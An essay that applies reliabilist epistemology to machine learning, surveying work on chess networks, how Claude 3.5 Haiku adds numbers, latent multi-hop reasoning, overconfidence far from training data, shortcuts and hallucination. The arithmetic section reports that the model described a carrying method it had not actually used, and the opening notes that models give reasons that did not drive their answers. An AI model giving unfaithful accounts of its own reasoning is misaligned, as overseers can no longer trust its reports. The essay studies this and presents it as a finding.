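Many philosophers have thought that a belief is better justified once a person has reflected on it and approved it. Hilary Kornblith challenges this in *On Reflection* (2012). The reason to reflect on a belief is that the process behind it might be unreliable, but reflection is also a psychological process and might be unreliable too. Requiring every process to be approved by another leads to an infinite regress, and exempting reflection from the requirement needs an explanation. Kornblith concludes that we should judge reflection as we judge any other process, by whether it leads to true beliefs.

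How often reflection helps is a question for experiments. Nagel cites psychological evidence that careful thinking makes people more reliable, other things being equal, but that it can go wrong when they are distracted or want a particular answer. People and language models also sometimes give reasons that did not influence their answers.

### Reliable over which cases?

Reliabilism faces the generality problem, which Goldman himself pointed out. Only a type of process can be right 80% of the time, and the process that produces any particular belief belongs to many types. Feldman and Conee give the example of Jones, who looks out of his window one evening and sees a shining disc. It is a luminous frisbee, and he clearly remembers giving one to his daughter, but he believes it is a flying saucer. He formed this belief by sight, which is generally reliable, but also by ignoring obvious evidence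 to the contrary, which isn't. He also formed it through an exact sequence of events in his brain that has probably happened only once. Reliabilism doesn't determine whether his belief is justified until someone decides which type matters.

Suppose the forager has been right about 78 of 80 mushrooms in beech woods and 12 of 20 in pine woods, so 90 of 100 overall. In a pine wood, her reliability is 90% if the relevant process is judging mushrooms, and 60% if it is judging mushrooms in pine woods. She has never been in a birch wood, so she has no separate record for one. Her overall figure is 90%, but only because most of her finds came from beech woods. Her record alone doesn't show which figure to use.

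Goldman suggested that the processes that confer justification might be limited to those that accept input with any content. This would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts, which wouldn't confer justification even if the Pope were infallible. But a similar restriction seems to rule out most learned detectors, because a skill at judging mushrooms applies only to mushrooms.

A related question is which environment a process must be reliable in. Goldman imagines a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so wishful thinking is reliable. He was unsure whether beliefs formed that way would be justified, but he considered judging a process by its reliability in our own world, wherever the person is. Similarly, if we judged the forager by her reliability at home, she would remain justified in a foreign country where most of her predictions were wrong. If we used her reliability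 abroad instead, she would lose her justification when she crossed the border, without noticing any change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, measured across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, measured in situations closely linked to the present one.

Papineau's account of the purpose of knowledge suggests a principled way to choose the class of situations in which to judge a predictor's reliability. People who want to avoid error don't know exactly what situations they will face, so they need processes that are reliable in all the situations their information leaves open. A forager who knows she will stay in beech woods can go by her record there, while one who might be sent anywhere needs a process that also works in other places. The same predictor can therefore be reliable enough for one user but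 not for another. But choosing the class this way doesn't provide a success rate for a kind of wood in which nobody has tested the forager.

Even when everyone agrees on the class, a high success rate can be misleading. *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler, 2005) describes a factory in which exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. Two inspectors each receive a detector. Smith ignores his, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in a thousand. Jones uses hers carefully but misjudges three widgets in a thousand. Adler argues that Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith can't, even though Smith is right more often. Smith would have stamped the widget "OK" even if it were defective.

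A reliabilist could answer that Smith is wrong about every defective widget, while Jones is right about 99.7% of them. That is a good reason to prefer Jones, since the factory wants to find the defects. But the reliabilist would then be choosing a narrower class of cases because of what the factory wants, rather than because of anything in the process.

Adler adds a third inspector, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects. If the reading is "OK", Bayes's theorem gives the chance that the widget is sound as

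(0.997 × 0.999) / (0.997 × 0.999 + 0.003 × 0.001) = 0.999997.

Even when the detector indicates a defect, the same method shows that the widget is still sound about 75% of the time, because false alarms outnumber real defects three to one. If Brown had to choose the likelier label for each widget, he would stamp them all "OK", just as Smith does. He would differ from Smith only in his confidence, which drops to 75% for about four widgets in a thousand, and the factory could examine those four again. Adler doesn't think Brown's case rescues reliabilism, but it shows that two predictors can give identical answers and still differ greatly in how useful their confidence is.

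### Reliabilism about algorithms

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to scientific computer simulations, which involve too many calculations for anyone to follow them all. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence for its reliability: checking the program and comparing its results with the world, testing whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

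In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to machine learning. He argues that an output is justified if it comes from a reliable algorithm, and that justification does not require showing how the algorithm works inside. Indicators of reliability include formal methods, measures of performance and the competence of the experts involved.

On this view, the algorithm's outputs can be justified in the way Goldman proposed even if nobody understands its internal steps. A researcher who knows the test results and the record also has evidence in Feldman and Conee's sense, so an evidentialist could agree that she is justified. Someone who knows none of this relies on other people to have checked, as the doctor relies on the hospital to test its program.

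*Reliability in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey by Thomas Grote, Konstantin Genin and Emily Sullivan, connects the philosophical debate with ideas from statistics. The usual statistical evidence that a model is reliable comes from testing it on cases that developers held back from training. This test estimates how often the model will be right about new cases from the same source, so it does not solve the generality problem when the source changes.

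Stefan Buijsman's *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2022) focuses on this problem. An AI system is typically reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible ones, so a reliabilist who counted every possible input would have to say that its users are never justified. Buijsman argues that one should measure reliability over cases that are similar to the actual input and concern the same sort of conclusion. For the forager, these would be her past verdicts on mushrooms that resemble the one in her hand. He also argues that describing the process more narrowly doesn't solve the problem.

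This fits the common case in which an input is unlike anything in the training data. But it requires a measure of similarity, and similarity can mislead when the relation between input and outcome has changed. The poisonous lookalike looks just like the mushrooms in past cases, and the forager has an excellent record with mushrooms of that appearance. Of the four kinds of evidence Durán and Formanek list, expert knowledge is most likely to help here, because a local botanist may know about the poisonous species before anyone has tested the forager's predictions against it.

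## Do neural networks infer their answers or match familiar patterns?

Whether a predictor's success on old inputs is evidence about new ones depends on how it gets its answers. It is if the predictor computes them by a sound procedure, but not if it looks them up in a table that lacks the new inputs. Nobody wrote the procedure a neural network follows, and it contains no table that people can simply read, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it gets its answers.

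### Why correct answers don't settle it

Suppose one program looks up sums in a table of all 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, while another adds column by column, carrying where necessary. Both return 95 for 36 + 59, and their answers differ only when a number is above 99, as in 136 + 59, because the table has no entry for it.

But a correct answer to a new question is still only weak evidence of a procedure. If someone deletes 36 + 59 from the table, the first program could fill the gap without a general method for adding, by averaging the neighbouring entries for 36 + 58 and 36 + 60 to get (94 + 96)/2 = 95. The schoolbook procedure also relies on a memorised table, which holds the 100 sums of single digits. Both methods therefore mix stored answers with computation, in different proportions.

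Experimenters can learn more about whether a network infers its answers by testing it on new inputs for which a stored pattern would probably give the wrong answer. They can also change something inside the network and check whether its output changes as it would if the network were following a particular procedure.

### Chess without search

Ordinary chess programs search by trying a move, then the possible replies, then the answers to those replies, and evaluating the positions they reach. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading search program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. Stockfish spent up to 50 milliseconds on each move and produced 15.3 billion scores.

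They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict the score from the position and the move. During a game, a simple program has the network score every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one. This is a form of amortised inference, since Stockfish did the searching before training.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Stockfish solved 99.8% with the same time limit it had when it labelled the training data.

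Memorised positions can't explain these results. Only 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set had appeared in training, mostly from the first few moves of a game, and 1.33% of the puzzle positions. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. They are right if they mean that it predicts similar scores. But a network could also do well on new positions by recognising thousands of small patterns, such as an exposed king or an undefended rook, and adding up their usual effects. The results don't show whether the network traces the consequences of a move.

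Not all of the network's failures show a lack of reasoning. The network receives only the current board, so it can't work out by reasoning that a position has already occurred twice and that a third occurrence would allow a draw. It was also slow to finish won games. The training data gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, however many moves it took, so the network could start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next move.

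Ruoss and colleagues added rules to deal with both problems. For example, when the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them, so a little search contributed to the ratings. A chess master who looked at the games also noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which search is good at preventing.

### Look-ahead inside a network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) examined the inside of a chess network to find out whether it takes future moves into account. They used the part of the program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without its usual search. This network has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists through 15 layers.

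In one chess puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, what it computes about h4 should affect the choice, even though no piece moves there for another two turns.

They tested this by activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle, then on a slightly altered board where the original solution no longer worked as well. They then repeated the first run but replaced the network's internal values for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, they also took the largest effect among the other squares, excluding the first move's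 square and the one they had altered. On average, this effect was equivalent to a smaller drop, from 50% to about 37%.

They also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero had at least as large an effect as a fall from 50% to 18%. They then trained a simple decoder to read the third move's square from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights. Decoding shows only that the information is present, but the patching and attention head results show that the network uses it.

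This evidence comes from positions where look-ahead was especially likely. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. The results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, where simpler patterns might be enough. They also concern only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several.

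Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and faint signs of it to the seventh. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider alternatives. But the effects varied greatly with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other cases. This looks more like a set of specialised routines than a general search.

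Finding a procedure inside a network doesn't guarantee that the procedure determines the answer either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the network ended up playing another. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker. Most of the puzzles (87%) involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the solution. In 97% of them, the network's separate estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

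Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers were applying a learned preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. In these positions, Leela had worked out the answer and then replaced it with the kind of move that is usually good.

### Strange boards and altered rules

Chess also makes it easy to create positions that are certain to be new to a network. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on Ruoss and colleagues' data after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network output its move directly and could output an illegal one.

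| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with piece combinations removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

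On new boards, the network's ability to make legal moves held up much better than its ability to choose good ones. A knight moves the same way however many knights there are, so a network that has learned how each piece moves can still make legal moves on a crowded board, but choosing a good move depends on how all the pieces work together. The four illegal moves in the puzzles also fit this explanation. In each, the network tried to move a piece that was shielding its own king, which is illegal because of where the other pieces are.

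The last column overstates some of the differences, because many moves at the start of a game are about equally good and a strong player would often choose a different move from Stockfish's first choice. But that can't explain the poor result on the boards full of knights, where only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten.

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. But against people on Lichess, its rating was about the same in both (1550 and 1571). The researchers suggest this is because people also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches as usual. Comparing a network with human players can therefore hide its dependence on familiar patterns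 if the humans share it.

In a third variant, Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Its input showed only the board, not the changed goal, so these defeats are weak evidence about whether it can reason towards a new goal.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They built an approximate copy of the model from "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested their explanations by suppressing or activating features in the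 original model.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating another for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activating one for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough because numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum picks out the right one.

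This method combines lookup with calculation. The model has memorised, as people do, that adding 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5, but it doesn't need a stored answer for 36 + 59. The same last-digit feature is active in very different texts. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960, dates from 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model can use a small lookup table in many calculations, including some that aren't written as sums.

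The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same two pathways as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn without such guidance how to do arithmetic in a single pass.

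Unlike the chicken sexers, who could say little about how they worked, the model produced a complete explanation of a method it hadn't used. The explanation is still useful for checking the sum, because the schoolbook method is valid and anyone can follow it. But it doesn't help predict which sums the model will get wrong, because errors in a rough estimate don't follow the same pattern as mistakes in carrying.

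Lindsey and colleagues say that their tools give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They add that the published examples are successes and that even these reveal only a small part of what the model does. The study therefore shows that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A model could answer a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a learned association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both. To test the two-step route, they suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated those for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced.

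An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), used 45,595 two-step prompts and found substantial evidence that models carry out the first step internally. Measuring how often they complete both steps is harder, because a correct answer may come from a shortcut. For example, the United States hosted the Summer Olympics in 1984, the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model asked which country hosted the Games in her birth year could answer correctly just because her name often appears near "United States".

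In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such questions. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and discarded every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of them. They also excluded questions whose answer a model could guess from part of the question. They then tested 41 models on the remaining questions, counting a question only if the model knew both facts separately and didn't write down the intermediate answer.

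Without writing out the steps, the best models answered about 80% of questions correctly when the intermediate step was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only about 6% when it was a year. Models did much better on both kinds when they could write out the steps. The figure for countries is based on only 166 of the 7,232 questions, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently. Still, the gap between the two kinds of question shows that a single score for "two-step reasoning" could be misleading.

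Invented facts rule out shortcuts more thoroughly, because no model can have seen them before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models on statements such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" and then asking who created Kevin's favorite language. The models often answered correctly, which they could do only by combining the new fact with one they already knew. But when both facts were invented, the models failed unless the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

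To find out what training must include for models to combine facts, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. These models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions that required two, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added texts that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. With the best mixture of texts, models correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people who were covered by the added texts but left out of the later question-and-answer training. They still answered only about 1% correctly for people the added texts didn't cover.

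Even the 76% may partly reflect recall, since the added texts covered the people in the questions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations specific to those people, not a general way of combining facts. They argue that larger models would have the same problem, but the example of Kevin, who was also new to the model, suggests that this claim is too strong. Perhaps his case was easier because Python appeared in many different contexts in the model's training data.

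Model size seems to matter. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a very simple question about birth years that required identifying an intermediate person first. All of them scored at least 99% on the one-step version, but most did little better than guessing on the two-step version. Only models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), reached about 50%. Their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. The leading commercial models are larger and have had more training, so these results don't show what those models can do.

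### When a shortcut stands in for the steps

Arithmetic with invented variables avoids the problem of remembered facts. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a small language model on short chains of equations, such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4,

and had it give the final value at once. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic wrapped around after 22, like a clock with 23 hours.

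When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model learned to work step by step. It trained on problems with up to five steps. In testing, it solved all problems of those lengths, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Activation patching showed that the model stored each intermediate result and used it in the next step. When Lin and colleagues prevented the model from using information from the previous equation, it could no longer solve the problems.

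They then trained another model on the same equations in shuffled order, and it could still solve some problems, but by a different method. The value of c above is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, so a model can get it by adding the numbers with their signs, without working out a or b. This shortcut fails if the second equation is b = 10 − a, because c is then 10 − 6 − 2 + 4 = 6, which requires reversing the signs of both 6 and 2.

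The model's errors matched this explanation. On five-step problems with the equations in the right order, it got 92% right when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 3–5% when more did. Guessing among the 23 possible answers would get about 4% right. Such equations hardly affected the model that had learned to work step by step, even in seven-step problems.

Large commercial models from 2024 had the same weakness when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues conclude that even the first model relied on a shortcut, because its method depended on the order of the equations. That standard is strict, since the model computed and reused intermediate results and could solve problems longer than any it had trained on. It is more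 accurate to say it had learned a real procedure that works only for equations in a certain order.

### Placing a system between lookup and inference

The same system can rely more on lookup for some questions and more on inference for others. Accuracy on new inputs helps show how much it relies on each only if the experimenter knows what answers a shortcut would have given. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no equations that subtracted a variable than on three-step problems with two such equations. A model that worked through every step should have done worse on the longer problems, so this comparison is better evidence of a shortcut than either score alone.

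Another test is to vary who or what a question is about while keeping its structure the same. A general procedure for combining facts should work for anyone whose separate facts the model can recall. If accuracy instead depends on whether the model was trained to combine facts about that person, its method is closer to lookup.

Experiments inside a network can provide more direct evidence. If changing an intermediate result changes the answer in the way the next step requires, as when California replaced Texas, the network is using that result. If the same component does the same job in unrelated contexts, it is more general than a stored answer, even if it is itself a small table. Both tests have to trace the computation to the output, because Leela's later layers can discard a solution that its earlier layers found. The model's own description of its method is much weaker evidence.

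A system that infers more of its answers isn't necessarily more reliable. A memorised table of single-digit sums is never wrong if its entries are correct, while a long calculation can go wrong at any step. Leela's tendency to play safe moves probably helps it in most games, and it does harm mainly in the unusual positions where a sacrifice wins.

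## Why can a learned predictor stay confident where it has no evidence?

A predictor's record may not reveal a weakness like Leela's preference for safe moves. A good record is still evidence, and statisticians can say how much it guarantees and under what condition. When that condition fails, the predictor's confidence depends on how its designers built and trained it.

### What a good test result guarantees

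Suppose developers hold back 10,000 cases from training, and the finished predictor gets 2.5% of them wrong. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that applies here. If the test cases are independent draws from one source, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true rate for that source by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of test cases. Setting this equal to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 when n is 10,000. So there is at least a 95% probability that the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. With only 100 cases the margin is 13.6 points. A forager who was right about 90 mushrooms out of 100 can therefore conclude only that her accuracy is probably above 76%.

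The bound holds for any predictor, whether it reasons from cases, looks up answers or applies weights that nobody understands. It also applies to confidence. If the predictor assigned 90% confidence to 1,000 test cases and got 900 right, its accuracy at that confidence level is probably between 86% and 94%. So one can check calibration without the training cases or any reasons for the predictions, which is a strong argument that learned associations can justify confidence.

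Developers must choose the predictor before the test. If they try hundreds of versions on the same test cases and keep the best, its measured error will probably be too low. New cases must also come from the same source as the test cases. The proof treats each test result as a random number, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and assumes that its average value is the error rate on new cases, which may not hold under distribution shift.

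For example, suppose a predictor errs on 2% of common mushrooms and 50% of rare ones. If 1% of the test cases are rare, its error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 2.5%. In a forest where 60% of the mushrooms are rare, its error rate rises to 31%. With a million test cases from the original source, we could estimate the first rate to within 0.14 percentage points, but we couldn't predict the second from that estimate.

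### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no learning method does well on unfamiliar inputs wherever they come from. Suppose the forager's notebook covers every kind of mushroom in the world except three. There are eight ways to label those three as edible or poisonous. If all eight are equally likely whatever the notebook contains, then every method, whether a neural network or a coin flip, gets 1.5 of the three right on average.

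That "if" is a very strong assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that the labels must have so little structure that learning some of them doesn't change the probabilities of the rest. Mushrooms have more structure than that, since similar ones are often related and contain similar poisons. The paper argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks' built-in preferences suit it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) argues that a general preference for simple patterns is enough for one algorithm to succeed on all structured problems. That preference is still an assumption, but a much weaker one than specific knowledge of mushrooms.

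The No Free Lunch theorems express mathematically Hume's point that any confidence about unseen inputs depends on an assumption about how they relate to the seen ones. The theorems apply equally to explicit inference, such as a forager counting matching entries. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies them even to scientists who choose hypotheses by cross-validation, which means testing each hypothesis on data held back from fitting it. A good test result is still informative, because if the labels had no structure, a predictor would almost certainly get about half of 10,000 unfamiliar test cases wrong, and the developers would notice.

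### A comparison between options

The theorems don't predict what a particular system will do with a strange input. For classifiers, part of the explanation lies in how they compute probabilities. A typical network gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores s₁, s₂ and so on into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of label k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …).

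Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 102 and 100, or −98 and −100. If someone shows a mushroom classifier a picture of a bus, "edible" and "poisonous" may both get very low scores, but their probabilities must still add up to 100%. The probabilities compare the options with one another and don't measure how familiar the input is.

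Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network can be extremely confident about inputs far from anything it was trained on. Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly with the input.

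A straight path from the zero input eventually enters a region and stays there. This is because there are finitely many regions, and they have no dents, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others widens without limit. If the gap is 2 at some point, the confidence is 88%. Five times as far from zero, ignoring constant terms, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although nothing along the way has provided any evidence for the increase. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels' scores change in exactly the same way within a region.

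Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a fixed number. That doesn't help here, because the confidence still becomes extreme, only farther from the training data.

Keeping the cases doesn't necessarily help either. The ridge regression predictor extrapolates just as far with its stored cases as without them, because it measures similarity by multiplying inputs, and that product grows as the new input gets larger. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks. Like the ridge predictor, radial basis function networks add up similarities to training cases, but their measure of similarity fades to zero with distance. This protects them far from every case, where all the scores approach zero and each of K labels gets a probability of about 1/K.

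The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a limit. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on images too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, then tested it on other images. They also trained a second version with added images of noise, penalising any confidence about them. The table gives each version's average confidence in its chosen label.

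| Images | Standard training | Training with noise added |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs of other kinds of object | 76% | 76% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |

With ten labels, a classifier with no evidence for any of them should give each one 10%. The added training achieved this for noise and greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, without making the network less accurate on its own task. It made no difference to confidence on photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training data. These photographs are the more realistic test, since a forager is more likely to meet an unfamiliar mushroom than random noise.

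*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that confidence in the original classes can't become arbitrarily high far from the training data. In ReLU networks, the extra class comes to dominate the original ones as distance from the data grows.

### Drift towards a constant

Other experiments seem to contradict Hein and colleagues. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight data sets of images and text, with changes such as blurring, drawings in place of photographs, and reviews by different customers. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions usually moved towards a constant close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency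 of each label in the training data, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object would move towards a probability of 10% for each.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the networks' internal signals. After training, each layer responds mainly to a few patterns common in the training inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced an output close to the training frequencies.

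Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs that grow larger and larger in one direction, so that even a poorly matched signal eventually becomes strong. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern of an image while keeping its pixel values within the normal range. The drift is also only a tendency and may not go far. In the table above, standard training gave 95% confidence on familiar photographs and 76–83% on everything else, which is lower but still far too high.

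A network's predictions can fail to drift towards the constant at all when a strange input happens to match what the network responds to. Kang and colleagues found this with images deliberately altered to mislead a classifier, and with a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved the age predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

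Even a classifier that falls back completely on its training frequencies when an input is unfamiliar isn't always safe. If 95% of the mushrooms in its training data were edible, it will give a totally unfamiliar mushroom a 95% chance of being edible. That figure comes from the forest where the training data was collected and isn't evidence about mushrooms in a different forest.

But designers can choose a better constant. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, always picking the same one earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant response is to decline. These networks declined more often as inputs became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same data almost never declined, and they scored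 much worse on the unfamiliar inputs.

### Shortcuts

None of these remedies helps if the unfamiliar input contains a shortcut that the predictor has learned to rely on. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training cases but not in general.

John Zech and colleagues described a medical example in 2018, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. Networks could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, perhaps partly from the markers that technicians place in the picture. Recognising the hospital could therefore help a network predict pneumonia without any evidence from the lungs.

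Zech and colleagues measured how often a method ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone did this 86% of the time. The trained network reached 93% on new X-rays from the two institutions it was trained on, but only 82% on those from a third, in Indiana. Testing on new patients from the same hospitals therefore overstated how well the network would perform at the third. The drop doesn't prove how much the network relied on the hospital, since the X-rays could have differed in other ways.

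Checking calibration wouldn't have exposed the shortcut. A program that identified only the hospital, and gave every Mount Sinai patient a 34% chance of pneumonia and everyone else 1%, would be perfectly calibrated on the combined data. With enough test cases, we could confirm this using Hoeffding's bound. But its estimates would be wrong for X-rays that looked like Mount Sinai's and came from a hospital where pneumonia was rare. The program might detect nothing unusual in those X-rays, so it would have no basis for lowering its estimate.

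### Facts that a language model has never seen

Language models often state falsehoods in the same tone as facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The paper explains such errors in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and the result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues assume that this text contains no mistakes, and show that errors follow anyway. They imagine using the model to sort birthday statements into true and false, with half the statements true and the rest random falsehoods. The model counts a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

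error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ.

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text in one particular respect. Pretraining tends to make δ small. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model can only guess which statements about an unfamiliar person's birthday are true, so it gets half of them wrong. When it writes such statements itself, nearly all of them will be false.

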